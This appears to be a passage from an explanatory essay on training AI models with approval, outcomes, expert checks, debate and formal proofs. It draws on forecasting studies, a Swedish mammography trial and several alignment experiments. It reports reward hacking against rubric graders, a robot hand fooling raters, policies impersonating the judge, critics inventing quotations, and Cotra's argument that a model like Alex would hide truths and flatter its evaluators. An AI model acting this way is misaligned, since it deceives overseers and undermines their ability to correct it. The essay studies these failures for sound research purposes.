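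The same approach works with financial results. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) trained models to investigate large American companies and predict the returns on their shares. The last return used in training was from December 2023 and the first test decision was from May 2025, so no test result could enter training. The final 30-billion-parameter model forecast returns better than every leading model it was compared with.

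An archive of past outcomes can be used to check predictions about elections and share prices, because the outcomes would have been the same whatever the model predicted. It can't show what would have happened if a client had followed a legal memo that the policy has just written.

### Noise

Good advice can lead to a bad outcome. Suppose one treatment works for 60% of patients and another for 50%, and a doctor tries each on one patient. If only one patient recovers, there is a 40% chance that patient got the worse treatment. The doctor needs about 390 patients per treatment for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

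Turtel and colleagues rewarded a forecasting model with minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Under this proper scoring rule, an honest probability earns the most on average, but a bolder forecast may earn more in a single case. For example, if an event has a true probability of 90% and it happens, a forecast of 100% earns more than a forecast of 90%.

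| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.10 |

The honest forecast earns the higher average reward, but GRPO can still favour the bold one because it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of two outputs, one with each forecast, the output with the better reward always gets an advantage of +0.71 and the other gets −0.71, however far apart the two rewards are. The bold forecast wins nine times in ten, so its average advantage is +0.57, even though its rare loss in reward is 19 times as large as its usual gain.

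Turtel and colleagues observed this overconfidence. When training divided by the standard deviation, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. They got the best accuracy from ReMax, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, and lower is better in both columns.

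| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes clearly helped, although the people betting on Polymarket remained much more accurate.

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured the effect of noise on training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model earned more reward the closer it came to the answer. For a second model, Levy replaced each answer with a random result, so an answer of 60 became 100 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise. After 512 problems, the first model got about 75% right and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only for using the right format, got about 67.5%, so rewarding closeness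 to the random results was worse than not rewarding accuracy at all.

Levy's models learned to answer 50% to every real question when the reward depended on outcomes, but they improved when it depended on Polymarket prices. However, Levy's training divided by the standard deviation, and Levy acknowledged in a note added in October 2026 that this weakens the outcome-based results. Turtel and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, and they also used at least 10,000 outcomes.

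Market prices are less noisy than outcomes because they combine many people's judgements, but this makes them another form of approval. A policy rewarded for matching the price will copy any mistake the traders share. Developers could train on prices and use outcomes to measure and correct the prices' errors, just as checks correct cheap ratings.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved questions and let it search for its own evidence. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it made fewer searches. On 265 questions, its Brier score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is tiny, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on the usual scale. The improvement in calibration is therefore better evidence of learning than the small lead over Opus.

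In all these experiments, every training question has an outcome. They show that a policy can learn from noisy outcomes, but they don't test whether a few outcomes can correct a policy that otherwise trains on approval.

### Many causes

A patient who follows a chatbot's advice may recover because of the advice, a doctor's treatment or the passage of time, and one recovery can't show which. Developers can still compare the average effects of two policies by randomly assigning users to one or the other. Other causes then affect both groups equally, apart from chance, so any remaining difference comes from the policies.

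This assigns credit to a policy as a whole. Developers can need fewer outcomes if they run both policies on every prompt and follow up only where the advice differs. Suppose the policies agree on 90% of prompts, and on the other 10% the better policy's advice succeeds ten percentage points more often. Its overall success rate is then only one point higher. If about half of all attempts succeed, detecting that difference takes about 39,000 outcomes per policy, compared with about 390 per policy when developers follow up only on the prompts where the policies disagree.

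### Advice nobody followed

In the human study by Liang and colleagues, buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, but people who bought nothing received no further information. The non-buyers' second rating couldn't reflect whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. A bank has the same problem when it judges its lending decisions by repayments, because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

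Inverse-propensity weighting helps only if every output has some chance of producing a result. A bank could meet this condition by approving a small random share of the applications it would normally reject, but a hospital can't do the same with treatments it considers dangerous.

Archives also have selection bias. Suppose developers collect questions in June about whether certain ministers will resign by the end of the year. Only the questions about ministers who have already resigned will have answers, so a policy trained on them would learn that ministers always resign. To avoid this bias in their test, Turtel and colleagues included only questions originally scheduled to close by the time they built the dataset.

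Scoring advice only when users follow it can also bring back the incentive to persuade. Suppose a policy earns 1 when a user follows its advice and succeeds, −1 when the user follows it and fails, and 0 when the user ignores it. If the advice works 55% of the time, the policy earns an average of 0.1 for each user who follows it. This rewards the policy for persuading users to follow its advice, even if their own plans would have worked 70% of the time. Developers can remove this incentive by comparing the results of users who receive the advice with those of a randomly chosen group who don't.

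### Influence on the result

A forecast can make itself come true, as with Armstrong and O'Rourke's companies, whose profits depended partly on published predictions. Questions from an archive avoid this problem because the policy can't change events that are already over. Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets based on their model's forecasts, which earned $52, compared with $39 for o1. Simulated bets can't move the market, but a policy that traded large sums could change the prices it was betting against.

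Advice is meant to influence the result, so developers have to define the result carefully. A shopping policy rewarded when customers keep what they bought can earn that reward by recommending better products or by making returns seem difficult. Hindsight ratings have a similar weakness, because the evaluator still remembers the conversation. A chatbot could describe a likely fault in advance as a sign of quality, and some customers might then be satisfied with it.

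### When an early measure improves and the outcome gets worse

Medical researchers often can't wait years for the outcome they care about, so they use a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that stands in for it. After a heart attack, for example, extra heartbeats are a sign of danger, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this practice between 1986 and 1989 with more than 1,700 patients in 27 centres. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more of the patients who took them died than of those who didn't. One of the drugs, encainide, often causes rhythm disturbances of its own.

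The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion in 1989 for when a surrogate is good enough. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, explains, the surrogate S must predict the true outcome T, and it must also capture the whole effect of the treatment Z. In simplified form, the second condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once we know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment they received must not change our prediction of their outcome. Extra heartbeats fail this criterion because, among patients with equally few of them, those taking the drug were in more danger. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

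Approval can fail it in the same way, with the policy in place of the treatment. In the invented example, 96% of the policy's approved answers were right early in training, and about 85% were right late in training. The same approval score therefore implies a different chance of being correct depending on which version of the policy wrote the answer.

A single early measure rarely captures everything, so Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several into a surrogate index:

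1. Take past cases with known long-term outcomes and learn to predict the outcome from the early measures.
2. Run a new randomised experiment and record the same early measures in both groups.
3. Calculate the predicted outcome for everyone and compare the group averages.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this method. The two groups must be comparable at the start, which randomisation ensures. The early measures, together with what was known beforehand, must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The relation between early measures and outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the past cases.

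Even if the whole effect passes through the early measures, a hidden common cause can bias the index. Enthusiastic customers may both use a service more and stay with it longer, which makes extra use look more valuable than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change can then increase short-term engagement while reducing long-term retention, a result known as the surrogate paradox.

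The index can work well in practice. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared its estimates with a company's actual revenue from customers after 18 months. After the first month, the two were statistically indistinguishable. But a policy that chose whom to target by directly maximising revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes companies that still use the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as their estimate of the long-run effect.

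The third assumption is the hardest to meet for a policy in training. Developers fit the index to data from users of earlier policies, and training a new policy to score high on it rewards any way of raising the early measures, even if the outcome doesn't improve. Developers can use the index to compare policies that weren't trained on it, but if they use it as a reward, it becomes another approval proxy.

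### A trial with 106,000 women

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening had both an early measure and a delayed check. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

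ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the number of cancers found at screening, which was the early measure, and the number of interval cancers, which was the delayed check. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years.

| | Found at screening | Interval cancers |
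|---|---|---|
| AI support (53,043 women) | 338 | 82 |
| Standard screening (52,872 women) | 262 | 93 |
| Ratio of rates | 1.29 | 0.88 |
| Total cancers observed | 600 | 175 |
| Total needed to detect this ratio | about 500 | about 1,900 |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. That makes ecancer's statement that AI support reduces these cancers by 12% too strong. The trial did achieve its main aim of showing that AI support doesn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%.

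The last row of the table follows from a standard approximation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio R between the rates in two equal groups, at the 5% level, a study needs a total of about

31/(ln R)²

events. What counts is the number of cancers, and interval cancers are rare. By the 3/d rule, screening about 1,700 women is enough to be 95% sure of seeing one. But 1,900 of them would require about 1.1 million women, nearly eleven times as many as in the trial. For half the effect, the number would be roughly four times as large again.

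The causes of interval cancers make the problem worse. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that some grow quickly after the screening, some are impossible to see on a mammogram, and the radiologist missed others. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report on the trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write that about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Even if AI support had caught all of these and prevented 30% of interval cancers, a trial of this size would have had only about a 60% chance of a statistically significant result.

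The trial also reported that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, a significant difference. This percentage depends on both the early measure, cancers found at screening, and the delayed one, interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its percentage would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening.

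The additional cancers are harder to interpret. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the others would probably have appeared in later years, some may never have caused harm, and part of the difference may be chance. Doctors treat the cancers they find, so nobody learns what would have happened to a particular woman without treatment.

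Researchers could use the trial's other results before the delayed check was complete. After 80,000 women had joined, Lång and colleagues checked that AI-supported screening was finding more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women, the lowest rate they considered safe. It found 6.1, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists, and the trial continued. The interval cancer results appeared in January 2026, about three years after the last woman joined. Even these results are an early measure of what matters most. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial didn't evaluate long-term outcomes.

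A larger British trial also relies mainly on early measures. The University of Warwick's *EDITH* page describes a plan to include 660,000 women in three groups. The primary outcomes are the rates of cancer detection and recall for further tests, and the researchers will follow the women for another four years. If the groups are equal in size, any two will contain 440,000 women, far fewer than the 1.1 million needed to detect a 12% difference at Swedish rates.

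The AI system has changed since the Swedish trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms from women whose later diagnoses were already known. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version. Because the outcomes were already known, the comparison showed without another two-year wait that the improvement on the early measure didn't extend to the cancers that screening had missed. It couldn't show how radiologists would have acted on the new scores.

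## What happens when even experts cannot verify?

Many questions never produce an outcome that could be used to check an answer. Nobody runs the trial that would settle an unusual medical question, and a legal memo may never be tested in court. Developers then depend on an expert's verdict, so a check compares the rater's approval with what the expert believes. If experts err predictably, training can teach the model to please the expert instead of the rater. Moya and colleagues' guarantees don't cover this case because they assume that checks return the right labels.

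### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose a policy answers 100 medical questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. An expert gives a reward of 1 to an answer she believes and 0 to one she doesn't. There are two panels of experts, and every expert on both is right 80% of the time. On the first panel, each expert has an independent 20% chance of misjudging any question, perhaps from haste. The experts on the second panel all rely on the same outdated textbook, which gives the wrong answer to 20 of the questions.

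| | Separate errors | Same textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each expert | 80% | 80% |
| How often two experts agree | 68% | 100% |
| Average reward for always being right | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average reward for repeating the textbook | 0.68 | 1.00 |

When the errors are separate, they add noise, but training still favours correctness because no policy can earn more reward than one that is always right. With the textbook panel, a policy that repeats the book's 20 mistakes earns more reward than a correct one, and the checks would put its accuracy at 100%. Ten times as many checks from the same panel would only make the developers more confident in that figure.

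The textbook panel also looks more trustworthy because its members never disagree, but they could all be making the same mistakes. When two experts give opposite verdicts on a question like these, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. The first panel's 32% disagreement therefore implies an error rate of at least 16%. For the textbook panel, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero, so its true error rate could be anything.

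### How often do experts disagree?

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. Other specialists in the same fields chose the writer's answer about 65% of the time. Skilled people from other fields did so 34% of the time with free use of the internet, and guessing would give 25%. The specialists' figure rises to 74% if we leave out clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. In the other 26%, the specialist may have been wrong, or the question may have been faulty.

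Researchers therefore often use a subset of 198 questions with stronger agreement among specialists. The best models now score about 94% on it. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that 5–10% of these questions are invalid, which puts the highest meaningful score at roughly 95%. A policy trained until it matched every answer in the key would learn some of the question writers' mistakes.

Humanity's Last Exam is a harder collection, meant to test models at the limits of specialist knowledge. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, had specialists examine the chemistry and biology questions. They concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points. The exam's organisers later reported 18% disagreement among experts on a health-focused subset, which would rise to 25% if one dissenting reviewer were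 enough to flag a question.

These numbers come from short questions whose writers believed they had settled the answer. Experts may disagree more about a long memo or a research plan. All the figures measure conflict between experts, or between experts and the literature, so they miss any mistake that the writer, the reviewers and the published research share.

### Which mistakes spoil training?

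In Arunkumar and colleagues' access-control task, a program computes the true score of every explanation, so they could compare different kinds of mistake. They made seven kinds of faulty checker, trained a model against each for 150 steps, and used the program to measure the results. The model's true score was 0.731 before training. The middle column of the table shows how often each checker preferred the worse of two prepared explanations. Ranges in the last column come from two runs.

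| Checker | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0% | 0.838–0.905 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 2–4% | 0.840–0.875 |
| Can't tell similar features apart | 3% | 0.806–0.844 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 9% | 0.865 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 4% | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 14% | 0.648–0.678 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 31% | 0.641 |
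| Ignores padding | 21% | 0.639–0.667 |
| Rewards relevant features, ignores irrelevant ones | 13% | 0.692 |
| Looks only at the decision, not the reasons | 50% | 0.714 |

A checker can be wrong about many cases without doing harm. Removing the most important access rule changed about 10% of all decisions, yet models trained with a rule missing did about as well as those trained on the exact score. The training method compares explanations of the same decision, so the checker mainly has to rank them correctly. For the same reason, an expert who is equally harsh on every answer to a question would do little damage. The textbook experts are harmful because they rank the wrong answer above the right one.

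Random errors did substantial harm at the higher rates. An explanation can cite any of ten features, so misreading each one 15% of the time means misreading at least one in about 80% of explanations. Such errors average out only if training collects enough verdicts, and 150 steps were too few. The checker that looked only at the decision failed because every explanation stated the right one. All of them earned the same reward, and in 137 of the 150 steps the model had nothing to learn from. An expert who can verify a conclusion but not the argument for it would have the same weakness.

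Arunkumar and colleagues also found that optimistic checkers, which on average score explanations too high, did more harm than pessimistic ones. They summarised the loss in true score as

loss ≈ β × s × u.

Here s is how often the checker prefers the worse explanation, and u is the share of training steps in which the scores differ enough for the policy to learn from them. The factor β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s at 20% and u at 60%, the loss would be about 0.22 for an optimistic checker and 0.09 for a pessimistic one. Training can push a policy toward answers that the checker overrates, whereas underrating a good answer mostly wastes a chance to learn.

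When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings, optimistic checkers again did more damage, but β fell to 0.57 and 0.18, so the formula is no use for predicting the size of a loss elsewhere. The researchers recommend a pessimistic checker where developers have to choose. For a human expert, that would mean withholding approval when in doubt. The experiments covered only models of up to about 4 billion parameters and one narrow kind of task.

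Few tasks have an exact score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger set of judges instead. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, and a grader marked each answer against a rubric, a checklist written for that question. As a reference, they used a panel of three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They call the panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth", although its members agreed with human specialists about as well as such specialists agree with one another.

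Every 25 training steps, they took the checklist items for which the model had just begun to earn credit and counted those that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 76–83% | 92% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

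The strong grader made far fewer mistakes, and their share didn't grow during training. But both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, the weak grader about seven times as often. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, gave credit for things the answer never stated, or accepted the right topic in place of the specific claim. Mahmoud and colleagues say they can't exclude the possibility that the panel makes some of the same mistakes, in which case the count leaves out the errors common to all of them.

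The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no judge. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and calculated how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the grader's scores kept rising. Developers could use this sign to decide when to stop training, but the researchers validated it mainly against the panel, so it may miss errors that the panel also misses.

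The judges' instructions also mattered. After the model was trained with the strong grader on medical questions, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and hardly any penalised false or irrelevant additions. An expert who follows such a rubric faithfully could approve the same bloated answers, so it makes sense for experts to judge some outputs without one.

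### When the policy knows more than the checker

An expert may also lack information that the policy has. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. To evaluate an action well, an overseer needs to know what the agent knows about it, and watching everything the agent does may not be enough. In his example, an agent defends a computer system against attackers. The overseer can look at every bit that crosses an interface and still learn almost nothing, because a harmless-looking sequence may cause enormous trouble.

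Plagiarism poses a similar problem. A policy asked for an original story can copy one it remembers from an obscure book, while the checker would have to search every book to be sure it hadn't. The checker can succeed with enough time and a good library, but in the security example, more time with the same data doesn't help an overseer who can't interpret it.

In early experiments on human feedback, a robot hand moved between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, and people approved. They could not have discovered the error by studying the same picture more carefully. But if developers know that the raters believed the hand was holding the ball, they can still infer from the approval that people want the ball grasped. They can then reward actual grasping if they have another way to detect it, such as a second camera. For a legal or medical question, they would need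 someone or something that understands what the expert missed.

### Extrapolating to better feedback

In 2022, Cotra, who also proposed sandwiching, considered whether a policy could learn from how feedback improves, and found the idea insufficient. The hope is that a policy trained on careful judgements that correct hasty ones might go on to satisfy judgements more careful than anyone can give.

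Cotra's argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* begins with a capable model called Alex, which a company trains mainly on human ratings. Cotra points out that whenever Alex knows its evaluators are wrong, it gets lower ratings for being honest than for agreeing with them. More thoughtful evaluators make fewer mistakes, but Alex then gains by exploiting the ones they still make.

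Cotra's *Appendices* to the essay apply this to training on several levels of feedback. In one example, Alex answers questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, and people who know better score its honesty. In another, it talks to third-graders while sixth-graders evaluate it, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders evaluate it, and so on. After many episodes, Alex might learn that someone better informed is always watching and that honesty is the safe choice.

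Cotra objects that the sequence has to end. Alex would understand that its designers can't keep supplying wiser evaluators, and it could act as if the best people they could plausibly hire were judging every episode. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s using only its most brilliant scholars as evaluators, Alex would still have received more reward by hiding some truths from them. Mixing evaluators with different biases would make Alex less certain whom to please, but it could look for clues about who was judging, and Cotra expects flattery to work on almost everyone.

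Better evaluators still reduce the reward advantage of dishonesty, even if they don't eliminate it. Suppose ordinary raters reject the truth on 20% of questions and the best experts reject it on 1%. Always telling people what they believe then earns an extra 0.2 per question with the raters but only 0.01 with the experts. Cotra accepts that training might produce an honest model if honesty earned almost as much and was simpler to learn, but considers this far from certain and expects the gap to be larger. According to the result of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training may stop at any policy that earns almost the maximum reward. That policy could be honest or could just please the experts, so the result allows for honesty without making it likely.

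Another reply is that Alex has unusually high situational awareness. A less capable model may lack information about who its best evaluators are or where they go wrong, so extrapolation might work for it. But that lack of information helps only when the evaluators' errors are scattered and hard to predict. If experts consistently reward the textbook's mistakes, training will reinforce those mistakes even if the model has no concept of a textbook.

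Researchers can also test the idea. In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, a call for research proposals, Cotra suggested training a model on evaluations that people make after one minute, ten minutes and an hour, then checking whether it also satisfies people who think for five hours. A model that had only learned to impress hurried evaluators should fail. Success would show that training can carry over to somewhat better judgement. But it wouldn't distinguish an honest model from one that aims to please the best evaluators its developers can find, because developers can find people to think for five hours.

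### From easier cases to harder ones

A related approach varies the problems instead of the evaluators. Developers train the policy on problems that experts can check reliably, hoping that what it learns will carry over to harder ones. They can test this by pretending that nobody can check some difficult problems with known answers, training only on the easy ones, and measuring accuracy on both.

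The rehearsal has to use problems that somebody can solve. Two policies could do equally well on all of these and differ only where no one knows the answer. If a policy can distinguish questions its checkers can verify from those they can't, it can be correct on the first kind and merely persuasive on the second. This can happen without planning. For instance, a habit of looking up figures may not apply to a question that no reference work covers.

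The access-control experiments include a modest test of this kind. Arunkumar and colleagues trained models on artificial rule systems, for which they had exact scores, then asked them to explain decisions by real systems with unfamiliar features. The exact reward had clearly improved results on artificial systems kept out of training. On the real systems, the share of cited features that were relevant rose only from 0.717 to 0.754, which could easily be chance.

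The bad habit transferred better. The model that had learned to pad its explanations kept citing nearly every feature, relevant or not. It got the highest combined score on the real systems because that score gave completeness enough weight to hide the padding. The researchers could detect the padding only because they also had an exact answer for the real systems. One experiment with small models can't show how training transfers in general, but it suggests that developers should test separately for habits picked up from a faulty checker.

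### Debate

A checker who lacks the policy's knowledge could get help from a second model that has it. In debate, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a judge decides. The judge may be unable to find a mistake in a long calculation but may recognise it once the critic points to the line.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on competition-style mathematics problems at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model provides the reward. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

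The same policy wrote a solution as the generator, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers kept the true answers out of this training and used them only to measure the results.

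| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The two-point gain is small, but it lasted. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, so developers without true answers would not have known when to stop.

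Without a critic, the policy also learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it began to accept unjustified steps. With a critic, the judge continued to work through the mathematics.

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. They think players will probably learn to exploit the judge in debate training unless developers restrict them. In a concurrent experiment they discuss, a critic learned to condemn correct solutions in such harsh language that a weak judge increasingly rejected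 them, but the solutions still became more accurate.

A weaker judge needs more help and is easier to fool. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply brought accuracy nearly back to that of the unrestricted judge with one critique, but the generator's replies were full of capital letters and accusations. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge. They found that debate improved on consultancy in code, logic and mathematics only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

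Cotra's *Appendices* raise the deeper concern that knowledge may be much easier to acquire than to explain. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this when they trained the critic with true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too resistant to persuasion or too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from it.

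If the doctors on the panel who trust an outdated textbook give more weight to trials than to the book, a critic might win by citing a newer trial. If they don't, the critic gets more reward for quoting the textbook against correct answers. Debate can correct an expert's mistake about a particular answer, but it has much more difficulty correcting a mistaken view of what counts as evidence. The mathematics experiments barely test this difficulty, since the judge and the policy had similar training and each problem had a definite answer.

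### Formal proof

Mathematics also has a check that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Suppose a model claims to have proved a conjecture in a field so specialised that most mathematicians would struggle to review the proof. Its developers could ask for the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

A Lean proof breaks the argument into steps small enough for a program to verify. Each step must follow, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions or results already proved. The program rejects a proof with a gap, however confident the writing. The policy can therefore write the formal version itself, even if it is far better at the subject than any reviewer.

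People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture they care about. A wrong definition could turn a hard problem into a trivial one, and the program would accept a proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, and an expert can read them without following the argument. Once the formal version exists, the check takes little compute, so developers can run it on every output instead of a sample.

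Few tasks allow this, because few have a formal statement of what a correct answer is. *Appendices* contrasts mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations can settle a question with little effort, with policy, economics and much of biology, where even careful studies are compatible with several conclusions. For example, a proof could show that a drug's safety for a particular patient follows from certain assumptions about the drug, but someone would still have to find out whether those assumptions are true.

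Software falls in between. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may omit something users need, much as the medical rubrics omitted penalties for false claims. The access-control task of Arunkumar and colleagues has an exact score because its artificial systems contain only 124,416 possible combinations of features, few enough for a computer to check them all.

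Programs can also check parts of other tasks. For example, a program can recalculate the figures in a tax return or look up whether a court case cited in a memo exists. Developers can run such tests on every output and save the experts' time for questions that no program can settle, such as whether the case supports the argument.
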